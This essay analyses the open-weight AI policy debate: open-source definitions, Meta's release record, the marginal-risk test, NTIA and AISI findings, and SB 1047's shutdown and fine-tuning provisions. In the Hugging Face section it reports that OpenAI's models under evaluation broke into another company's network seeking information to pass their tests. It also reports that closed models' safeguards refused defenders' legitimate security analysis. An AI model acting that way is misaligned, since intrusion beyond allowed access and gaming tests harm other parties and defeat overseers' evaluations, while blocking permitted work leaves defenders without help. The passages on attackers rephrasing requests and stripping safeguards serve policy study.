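By then the Open Source Initiative had published its 2024 definition of open-source AI, which requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers need not publish data they cannot legally share, which some open-source advocates considered too lenient. Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* endorsed the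 definition, but Meta said it disagreed with it.

Llama 2 and IBM's Granite 3.0, a language model from October 2024 with 8 billion weights in its main version, compare as follows.

| | Llama 2 | Granite 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public |
| Licence | Meta's own, with limits on large firms, outputs and uses | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Information on training data | General description | Technical report on sources and filtering |
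| Code that trained the model | Not published | Not published in full |
| Alliance's working definition | Depends on the meaning of "permissive" | Met |
| Initiative's 2024 definition | Not met | Probably not met, because of the training code |

Programmers normally call a licence permissive if it imposes almost no conditions, as Apache 2.0 does, and Llama 2's licence imposes too many to qualify. But the Alliance explained the word by adding that the licence should allow research and commercial use, and Meta's allows both for nearly everybody. The Alliance probably intended this looser meaning, since its founders had listed Llama 2 among their open models and Meta was still one of its leaders. It is not clear that either company's model would have qualified under the Initiative's definition, but Pythia passed the Initiative's review.

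The difference mattered in practice because the AI Alliance asked the government, in the same comment, to favour open models. It wanted federal agencies to give them priority in purchasing where feasible, and it opposed export controls on them. A looser definition would let more of Meta's products benefit.

Other requests in the comment are harder to explain by company interest alone. The Alliance suggested that the White House work with Congress to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This public programme gives researchers computing power and data. Making it permanent would lower the barrier that Widder and colleagues considered most serious, although they noted that such programmes usually rent their machines from the same large cloud companies.

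### Interests on every side

Defenders of the two coalitions could point out that their supporters and critics partly overlapped. Amba Kak, who signed the Joint Statement, worked at the same institute as Myers West, and Myers West attended the first Columbia Convening. Another signatory, Paul Keller, came from the European think tank Open Future. In *AI and the Commons* (2024), Open Future accepted the criticism of open-washing, agreed that openness alone is no "magic bullet" and called for investment in public digital infrastructure.

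This reply is weaker for the Alliance. Lazzaro thought that CERN, the National Science Foundation and the many universities gave the Alliance "some sense of balance". Their membership is good evidence that researchers outside the companies wanted open tools, but the Alliance wrote that its comment did not represent the views of any particular member.

A more basic reply is that a company can profit from a true statement. If open models help researchers find flaws, they do so whether or not Meta also hoped to damage OpenAI. Commercial motives likewise don't disprove the safety arguments of companies that keep their models closed. OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 as too dangerous to publish, released it that November, and later sold access to much stronger models. When it kept the details of GPT-4 secret in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety. Widder and colleagues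 described OpenAI's proposal to regulate only models more capable than its own as "regulation as a moat". They also noted that Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and owned GitHub, could gain from either side's lobbying.

Motive matters when people ask to be believed on their word. Mozilla's signatories gave no example to support their claim about scrutiny, so readers had only the signatories' experience and independence to go on. It was reasonable to trust that claim less from LeCun, whose employer released open models, than from Kak, whose employer criticised the companies that did. When a claim comes with data or a worked argument, readers can check the evidence and need to know much less about who paid for it.

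Openness can also serve a company's interest and the public's at the same time. The AI Alliance told the government that open models probably push closed developers to lower their prices, which would hurt those developers and help their customers. AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) reports that cheaper open models from Chinese developers did lead American companies to cut prices. This counts against the view that open models cannot produce meaningful competition. It does little to weaken the larger argument about concentration, since the Chinese developers were themselves well-funded companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

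### Meta's conduct after 2023

If Meta released models because it suited the business, one would expect it to have stopped when that changed, and for a while it did. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change in strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, Meta introduced a new flagship model, Muse Spark, and kept its weights private.

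The company changed course again on 10 August. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that runs on a personal computer, and Zuckerberg published a long essay defending open models. Griffin and Wagner (2026) report in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that he rejected the idea that AI can be safe only under "an extreme concentration of power". His argument closely resembles the Joint Statement's attack on the "only path" to safety and overstates the other side's view in the same way.

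Zuckerberg also defended distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 had forbidden people to distil that model. The principle may still be right, but Meta adopted it when it became useful to the company. In 2023 Meta was protecting a popular model from imitation, while by 2026 it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had more to gain from learning from others.

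On 15 October Meta published the weights of its flagship model as Muse Spark Open, as it had promised in August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* adds that it can run on two Apple desktop computers. That partly answers the complaint about computing costs, at least for a single office, but serving thousands of customers still takes a data centre.

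Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that the new licence also requires a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model through an API. Under the Llama 2 licence, a medium-sized cloud company could have sold such access without asking Meta. DeepSeek sets no such limit on its models. Meta does let people use Muse Spark Open to train smaller models, in line with Zuckerberg's essay.

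This record partly supports the charge. Meta decided model by model whether to publish, and it wrote the terms to protect itself from whichever competitors worried it at the time. The simplest version of the charge, that Meta gave models away only because it was behind, fits less well, because Meta was still behind in April 2026 when it kept Muse Spark closed. IBM also had commercial reasons for openness, since it sells services to companies that use AI. It released Granite 4.0 under the Apache licence in October 2025, while Meta was turning away from open release. Company interest explains why both firms wanted the freedom to publish, but it does not predict very well when they used it.

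Meta's record does not show that the arguments of 2023 were wrong or insincere. LeCun kept arguing for open models after he left Meta, which suggests that he meant it, though by then he had his own start-up. The record casts more doubt on the hope that open models would become the platforms everyone depends on, because that requires someone to keep publishing strong new ones. A hospital that had built on Llama 2 could still use it in April 2026, but it had no right to the weights of Muse Spark.

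## Whether publishing weights makes AI safer

The Joint Statement's signatories and Elizabeth Seger's group disagreed about whether publishing a powerful model makes people safer, a factual question that evidence could settle regardless of who profits. For most of 2023, however, the two sides measured different things. Critics of open release pointed out that a published model could draft a phishing e-mail or describe a dangerous virus. Supporters answered that anyone with a search engine could find much the same help.

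### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to compare the two sides' findings. It defined marginal risk as how much worse open models make deliberate misuse than it would be with closed models or older technologies such as web search. Its 25 authors included Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against licensing the year before, and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. At least four of them had signed the Joint Statement. The test therefore came largely from people sympathetic to openness, but it can count against a release, as it did in one of the paper's two examples.

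They began with the fact that people can run an open model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. This lets a hospital keep patient records in the building, and it also lets a fraudster work unobserved. To find out how much the fraudster gains, an analyst takes six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and by what method. A lone hacker and a state intelligence service work differently.
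2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Present evidence of what the release adds, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Biological weapons show why the order of the steps matters. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues asked whether future open models would give many people access to pandemic agents. An open language model can give accurate information about such pathogens, but much of that information is on the public internet, so at the second step most of the apparent danger proves to have existed already. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, in which language models did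 not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack compared with the internet alone. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, one for each common fear: phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven, including the paper by Seger's group, skipped steps or left them incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues argued that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models increase the danger, though they did not call the studies wrong. Researchers had covered different steps and assumed different things about the rest, which helps explain why they disagreed so sharply.

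Kapoor and colleagues examined two threats and reached opposite conclusions. One was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to search other programs for security flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools with better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models, and judged the marginal risk low. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably catch this misuse, because a security engineer and an attacker may ask a model the same question.

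Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed considerable marginal risk for non-consensual sexual images. People had been able to make such forgeries in Photoshop for years, but it took skill. Someone could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no skill could then use it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so there was no realistic way to recall them. Kapoor and colleagues recommended action against the specially tuned versions and the spread of the images.

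The test has limits, most of which its inventors stated. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding one, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to publish. It covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. The inventors also set aside scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, the main worry of people such as Yoshua Bengio. In their verdict on vulnerability detection, they explicitly assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

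### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 people a year each try once to break into a company's network, and that a share s = 2% succeed with a search engine and free tools. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. With a model's full help, a larger share m would succeed. If the developer publishes the weights, every attacker can get that help, because people who hold a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards cheaply. Compared with web search, the release adds 1,000 × (m − s) successful attacks a year.

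Now suppose a company already sells access to an equally capable closed model. A share b of the attackers get past its safeguards, for example by rephrasing their requests, and the rest use the search engine instead. The success rate with the closed model is bm + (1 − b)s. Publishing the weights raises this to m, an increase of (1 − b)(m − s).

| Added successful attacks per 1,000 attempts (assumed numbers) | Weaker model, m = 3% | Stronger model, m = 20% |
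|---|---|---|
| Compared with web search | 10 | 180 |
| Compared with a closed model that half the attackers can misuse (b = 50%) | 5 | 90 |
| Compared with a closed model that one in ten can misuse (b = 10%) | 9 | 162 |

Publishing a model's weights adds less risk when compared with a closed model than with web search, and the added risk shrinks as the closed model's safeguards get weaker. If every attacker could bypass those safeguards, publishing the weights would add no risk. Opponents of open release must therefore show that closed safeguards work, while defenders who point to the failures of those safeguards are also conceding that the closed model is dangerous.

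In this example, capability matters more than the baseline. Moving from the weaker model to the stronger one multiplies every figure by 18, while changing the baseline at most halves it. So a researcher who tested a 2023 model and found almost no added risk and a colleague who feared later models could both be right.

Every figure in the table is above zero, but the Joint Statement makes the stronger claim that openness reduces danger. For that to hold here, publication must also help the defenders. Let d be the fraction of otherwise successful attacks that publication lets them stop, beyond those they could have stopped with the closed model. Publication makes the company safer only if m(1 − d) is less than bm + (1 − b)s. Compared with the leaky closed model, d must exceed about 17% for the weaker model and 45% for the stronger one. Compared with the well-guarded closed model, d must exceed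 81% for the stronger model. The example keeps the number of attackers fixed, which favours publication if a free tool leads more people to attempt attacks.

### How the coalitions used the test

President Biden had ordered a study of open weights, and NTIA, the Commerce Department agency carrying it out, collected comments until 27 March 2024. Two days before the deadline, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, sent a joint letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. In *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), 23 organisations and 24 academics asked her to base policy on "clear evidence of marginal risks". Officials who feared that open models would help disinformation campaigns, for instance, should first ask how easily people could run such campaigns with OpenAI's closed image generator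 DALL-E 3 or with Photoshop, they wrote.

The signatories were more careful than those of the Joint Statement, and accepted that openness may make some risks worse. For those risks they wanted narrow remedies, such as enforcing civil rights law. They opposed broad export controls on weights, which they thought might also breach the constitutional protection of speech. Mozilla summarised this as a preference for regulating AI applications over regulating models, which is closer to IBM's position than to Mark Surman's submission to the Senate four months earlier.

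The letter's evidence on marginal risk was the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which eight of the 24 academics who signed the letter had co-written. One of the eight, Joelle Pineau, was listed under Meta in the paper and under McGill University in the letter. This overlap means the letter was not a second, independent judgement, but it does not weaken the paper's method, which anyone can apply.

The letter also set a higher standard of evidence for risks than for benefits. The signatories wanted clear evidence of a danger before the government acted on it, but they asserted that open models often bring significant marginal benefits. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that the size of the economic benefits was "largely undocumented". Mozilla's announcement went further and stressed the "limited evidence" that open models create new risks. For most of the threats in Kapoor and colleagues' paper,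 the evidence was limited because nobody had measured the added risk, and for sexual images they had found a considerable added risk.

The AI Alliance responded separately. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the Alliance asked for independent research into reliable ways of assessing marginal risk, risk-management frameworks suited to open models, and rules that take the benefits of open models into account. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, was blunter. It thought that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks and that developers should be free to publish weights even for the most advanced models.

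NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments. Most commenters who discussed the test accepted it, but they did not all want the same comparison. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024) pointed out that developers can also release a model in stages or give full access only to selected people. A government could compare open release with any of these arrangements, and the value of b differs for each.

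### "At this time"

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) adopted the test and made it stricter. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with smaller models or other technologies, and greater than with the open models already in circulation.

The last condition makes sense, because nobody can recall the earlier models. But it also allows danger to build up unnoticed. Suppose six developers publish in turn, and each release raises the attackers' success rate by three percentage points, taking it from 2% to 20%. Each release adds only 30 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts compared with the one before, but together they add 180. NTIA warned against reading its own test complacently, and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another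 one.

NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought phishing might be the most significant part of it in the near term. It concluded that the evidence didn't justify either restricting open weights or permanently ruling out restrictions, and that the government should therefore not restrict them "at this time".

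This was weaker support for openness than its advocates might have wished. NTIA observed that tests of released models reveal little about the next generation, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had published the dangerous model. The letter's demand for clear evidence has the same problem, because a government that waits for proof of harm from published weights cannot prevent the publication that provides the proof.

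NTIA recommended that the government monitor AI development in three stages. The government would collect evidence through research, audits and tests, compare it with thresholds set beforehand, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA considered tests of closed models particularly important because open models tend to reach the same abilities months or years later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted officials to measure it. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

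NTIA illustrated the scheme with a table of hypothetical thresholds for weapons. If a model enabled someone with a specialised master's degree to make a weapon from materials sold without legal restriction, officials should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. The table usefully showed what evidence would change the policy, although NTIA offered it only as an example.

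The clearest documented harm, fake sexual images, fell partly outside NTIA's study. The executive order had defined the models to be studied as having at least tens of billions of weights, and people make these images with much smaller ones. NTIA discussed the images anyway and recommended looking beyond model size.

The AI Alliance welcomed the NTIA report and quoted its main recommendation, including the words "at this time" and the call for monitoring. The quotation ends just before the sentence in which NTIA advises the government to keep the option of restricting some future weights.

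### The Alliance and the duty to withdraw a model

Meanwhile, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department, was drafting AI 800-1, voluntary guidance for developers. In the draft, NIST asked them to anticipate and measure misuse of their models and to reduce it before and after release. In its comment, the AI Alliance urged NIST to adopt the marginal-risk standard and to apply the guidance to everyone who handles a model, not mainly to the developer who first trains it.

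The Alliance's reasoning resembled IBM's case for precision regulation: summarising a restaurant's lunch menu carries less risk than summarising possible terrorist threats, and the company that deploys the model knows which it is doing. The Alliance also objected that NIST had recognised several risk-management problems as unsolved, then written recommendations as if developers already had the solutions.

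The Alliance objected most strongly to NIST's recommendation that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release. It called this inconsistent with "the very nature of open foundation models", much of whose value comes from the absence of central control. It suggested that others could carry out some of these duties more easily, while developers of open models would test them for misuse before release, publish safety tools and user guides, collect reports of harmful outputs, and reward people who find flaws.

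The Alliance was right that a developer of open weights cannot perform the duties NIST described, and guidance that nobody can follow is of little use. But the marginal-risk test, which the Alliance endorsed in the same document, requires measuring the difference those controls make. In the worked example, making the stronger model public would allow 162 successful attacks per 1,000 that a closed developer would prevent with controls that stop nine attackers in ten. A standard that ignored the controls because open developers cannot have them would leave out that difference.

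The proposed substitutes, like the tools discussed at Mozilla's second Convening, do little against criminals. Sharing the duties with others is more promising. Kapoor and colleagues noted that companies hosting open models know which models their customers run, so developers might arrange monitoring with them. NTIA thought large models were more likely to run in commercial data centres. Monitoring by hosting companies would not cover someone with enough hardware to run a model themselves.

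### How far open models trail

In 2024, NTIA could only recommend measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a measurement of this gap for cyberattacks in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

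AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, graded from beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a complete attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had only a few such simulations.

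The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so about 71 attempts with V4-Pro cost the same as one with Opus. If each of those 71 had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one would succeed about half the time. A test that measures only the success rate per attempt can therefore understate how much a cheap model helps an attacker. However, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, who might notice repeated failed attempts.

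These findings weaken the assumption behind Kapoor and colleagues' favourable verdict on vulnerability detection. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and some expert-level tasks in 2025. They now also outperform specialists with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. NTIA's finding that models offered nothing beyond the internet is therefore probably out of date, although answering questions well is not the same as making a weapon.

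Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without the same controls. How much harm the later open release adds depends partly on whether they use that time. AISI could not say whether open models would soon reproduce the large jump in cyber ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, suggests a longer wait for the hardest skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American systems at offensive cyber tasks.

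### The attack on Hugging Face

The best recent evidence for the other side came from an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into the company's network. The security team first turned to leading closed models, through their commercial interfaces, to analyse the intruder's activity.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains why this failed. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. No attacker data or stolen passwords left the company's systems. SC Media quotes Hugging Face's resulting advice to have a capable model vetted and ready to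 run in-house before an incident.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been evaluating. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the models were looking for information that would help them pass OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had kept the weights private, which lets a developer supervise its customers but did not stop its own experiment from reaching another company's network.

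Kapoor and colleagues had anticipated the defenders' trouble when they doubted that closed developers could tell legitimate searches for software flaws from malicious ones. In the worked example, strict safeguards lower b, the share of attackers who can misuse the closed model, but they can also block defenders. When that happens, open weights give defenders more that they could not otherwise have had, so d rises. Counting only the blocked attackers therefore overstates the safety of closed models.

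The incident is still only one case, described by a company with a commercial interest in open models, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not name the American model that refused. Closed developers could also reduce the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, but defenders who want to keep passwords and attack data in-house would still need a model on their own machines. Attackers can also use GLM-5.2. The incident is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency, but it does not show how often they help attackers.

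### What would settle the point

Someone would have to measure attackers and defenders in the same experiment, for one threat at a time. On the attacking side, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to three groups and have them try to break into a simulated network. One group would have only the internet, another a closed model with its normal safeguards, and the third an open model they could alter freely. Their success rates would directly give s, the closed-model rate and m, respectively. For biological threats, the volunteers would have to work with harmless substitutes.

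Other volunteers would defend the same kind of network, some with the closed model and some with the open one, and researchers would count the intrusions each group stopped and measure how long it took. Hugging Face's "hours" instead of "days" is a single observation of this kind, without a comparison group. If the open model helped defenders more than it helped attackers, the Joint Statement's claim would hold for that threat and that model.

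The size of such a trial depends heavily on how dangerous the model is. For the stronger model, the assumed success rates are 20% if it is published and 11% if it is closed. Researchers could detect that difference with about 250 people in each group, using the usual statistical standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the weaker model, the assumed rates are 3% and 2.5%, and each group would need about 17,000 people. A small marginal risk is therefore almost impossible to demonstrate, which may be one reason the early studies left it unproved. A government institute should be able to afford a trial that could detect a large one.

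Trials also take time. Researchers would have to test a new closed model soon after its release, as a stand-in for the open models that will follow it. They would have four to seven months to finish, based on AISI's current estimate for cyberattacks.

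## Whether frontier rules would have shut out open models

Both coalitions warned that rules for frontier models would shut out open ones. A law can do this without banning open release, either by requiring something that only a company with the weights on its own servers can do, or by making a publisher responsible for what others later do to the model. California's SB 1047 is the fullest test of the warning. Mozilla and the AI Alliance both opposed the bill, and Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, revised it several times in response to complaints about open source.

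Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. By then he had amended it several times, and the April version had alarmed developers of open models.

### The spring text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, defined a "covered" model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order. The bill also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024.

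The performance test would have covered smaller developers as training became more efficient. If training costs kept falling as fast as the cost of matching GPT-3 had, a model with performance that cost $100 million to reach in 2024 would cost about $13 million in 2026 and under $5 million in 2027, and it would still be covered.

The duties turned on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". This meant that people could use it to bring about one of the following harms, in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model:

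- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in a way that would be criminal if a person did it;
- other threats of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect the weights from theft, write a safety protocol with specific tests, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, it had to take reasonable measures to stop people from using the model, or any derivative model, to cause one of these harms. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

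A developer could avoid most of these duties through the "limited duty exemption". Earlier drafts called this a "positive safety determination" and required developers to consider it before training, but the April amendments made it optional. To qualify, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for later changes to the model. It could do this before training if it expected the model to be no more capable than an existing safe one, or after training by testing the model. Either way, it had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

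The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. A court could award damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or up to 30% for later violations. If the model caused harm or posed an imminent threat, the court could order the developer to delete the weights. Unlike the kind of licensing scheme Sam Altman had proposed, the rules did not require developers to get the state's permission to train or release anything.

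### The Alliance's objections

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, published in May 2024, objected mainly to the bill's shutdown requirement. The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The Alliance said the bill did not explain how a developer could do this with downloaded copies of an open model.

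Wiener later wrote that he had never meant to cover copies a developer no longer held, but the bill's wording fit the Alliance's reading better than his. The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other private organisation, so "a person" could be anyone with a copy. A developer facing a penalty of 10% of its costs would have had to plan for that reading.

The Alliance also doubted that any model would qualify for the exemption, partly because, it said, developers had to decide before training whether a model qualified. But the bill also let them qualify after training, by testing the model. The California Chamber of Commerce went further, claiming that the bill created a "catch-22" that stopped developers from training frontier models at all. But a developer without the exemption could still train a model by meeting the bill's ordinary duties.

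The Alliance's objection about fine-tuning was much stronger. A model counted as having a hazardous capability even if the danger appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it. Suppose a model knows ordinary biology and refuses questions about pathogens. If specialists could fine-tune it on virology data until it gave real help with a weapon, the developer could not claim the exemption. The Alliance replied that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything", which made the requirement nearly impossible to meet.

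Testing modified versions of an open model makes sense because an attacker would use those versions. A test of the original model with its refusals intact would reveal little. The April text was flawed because it set no limit on how much training the experts could add. With enough new data and computation, they would be building much of the dangerous ability themselves, and the bill would still have attributed it to the original developer.

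The Alliance acknowledged that nobody had yet published a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but said the bill "seems intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". The bill's performance test partly supports this claim, because it permanently tied the rules to what the largest models of 2024 could do. But the test does not show that anyone intended a freeze, and developers could still publish a covered model if it qualified for the exemption.

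The Alliance's preferred remedy was to regulate high-risk applications instead of model development, in line with IBM's precision regulation. If the legislature kept the bill's structure, the Alliance wanted three amendments:

1. Make the exemption feasible for responsible open-source developers.
2. Where the exemption does not apply, limit developers' obligations to situations they control.
3. Add specific exceptions for open source throughout the bill.

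The AI Alliance cited the Joint Statement as evidence that "over 1,200 individuals" shared its view that open development is safe and secure. Signing the statement did not commit anyone to opposing this bill. The Alliance also claimed the support of 25 leading experts, probably Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who wrote the marginal-risk paper. That paper's findings were more mixed.

### What Wiener changed

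Criticism grew in May and June. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an analysis by the research company Answer.AI, argued that the bill's actual effect was very different from what Wiener seemed to intend. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported fears that companies like Meta would close their models to avoid liability, leaving start-ups that could not afford to train their own without any. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". Wiener publicly answered these claims and told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

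The California Legislature amended the bill in early June, and an Assembly committee rewrote much of it later that month. The Legislature passed the final version on 28 and 29 August. The provisions that mattered most to open models changed as follows.

| | 16 April | 5 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing | The same, but a state agency would update the number of operations from 2027 |
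| Exemption | Developer can "reasonably exclude" danger | Developer can give "reasonable assurance" of safety | None |
| Shutdown duty | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster | Only copies and derivatives the developer controls |
| Responsibility for a fine-tuned model | Stays with the original developer | Passes to whoever adds more than 25% of the original computation | Passes to whoever uses at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million |

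The new cost test reversed how the bill's reach would have changed as computing got cheaper. The April text would have covered smaller and smaller developers, while the final text would have covered only those with a large budget. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million to train and no longer been covered. If the price of an operation halved, a developer could have used up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied. The state agency could not change the dollar figure.

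The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained the other changes in its June analysis. It dropped the exemption because it saw little sense in excusing some models from a bill based on the idea that all models of this size were inherently risky. It also redefined shutdown so that developers could build the capability into the hardware that runs a model, and excluded derivatives beyond the developer's control. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain a kill switch.

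This met part of the Alliance's second request. Its first request became irrelevant when the exemption was removed, since every covered developer then had duties. Wiener did not add general exceptions for open source, but he reserved a seat for the open-source community on a new Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the agency's rules.

Wiener defended the amended bill in two letters. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) rejected as false the claim that the bill would effectively ban open release. He wrote that the shutdown duty did not apply once a model had left its developer's possession, and that the large laboratories had already promised to do the required tests. He also pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer under existing law, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. He repeated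 the point about shutdown in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), addressed to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California.

His answer on shutdown was right about the amended text, but his answer on liability was less complete. The bill added duties to existing law, which increased a developer's total exposure, and the attorney general could act against an imminent threat before any harm occurred. The final text also voided contract terms that shifted this liability to users, so a developer of open weights could not use its licence to make whoever modified the model liable instead.

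The original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives, even those it did not control, would not cause or materially enable a critical harm, the final text's term for the catastrophes listed earlier. Responsibility moved to somebody else only after fine-tuning on a huge scale, as *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats, also explained. Hardly anyone adapting an open model would spend the $10 million this required. Stanford's Alpaca had cost less than $600 to fine-tune.

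The Assembly committee itself doubted that a developer could vouch for so many possible versions. It noted that GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments, while OpenAI said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour. Those examples come to about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth of the original training text. The committee's answer was to let officials adjust the thresholds later, which would have left the problem unsolved at the start.

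Under SB 1047's final definition of a derivative, a fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $600. The exclusion was probably a drafting error, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide favorable to the bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version.

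### One model under two versions

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights. Both versions cover this model. The company tests it, then pays outside experts to fine-tune it and try to make it dangerous.

If the experts fail and the results are clear, the company can publish under either text. Under the April text, it would have certified that the model was exempt, which ended the shutdown duty. Under the final text, it would have had to keep test records, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance. Those statements were due for as long as the model remained in public use, which a company cannot end once others have copied the weights. The paperwork would cost money, but little compared with $150 million.

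If the experts found no dangerous ability but could not rule one out, the company had no exemption under the April text, because it could not "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger. It still needed to be able to shut down the model, so on the Alliance's reading it could not lawfully publish. Under the final text, it could publish if it had taken reasonable care and the remaining risk was not unreasonable. The amendments made their biggest difference in cases like this, which are common in safety testing.

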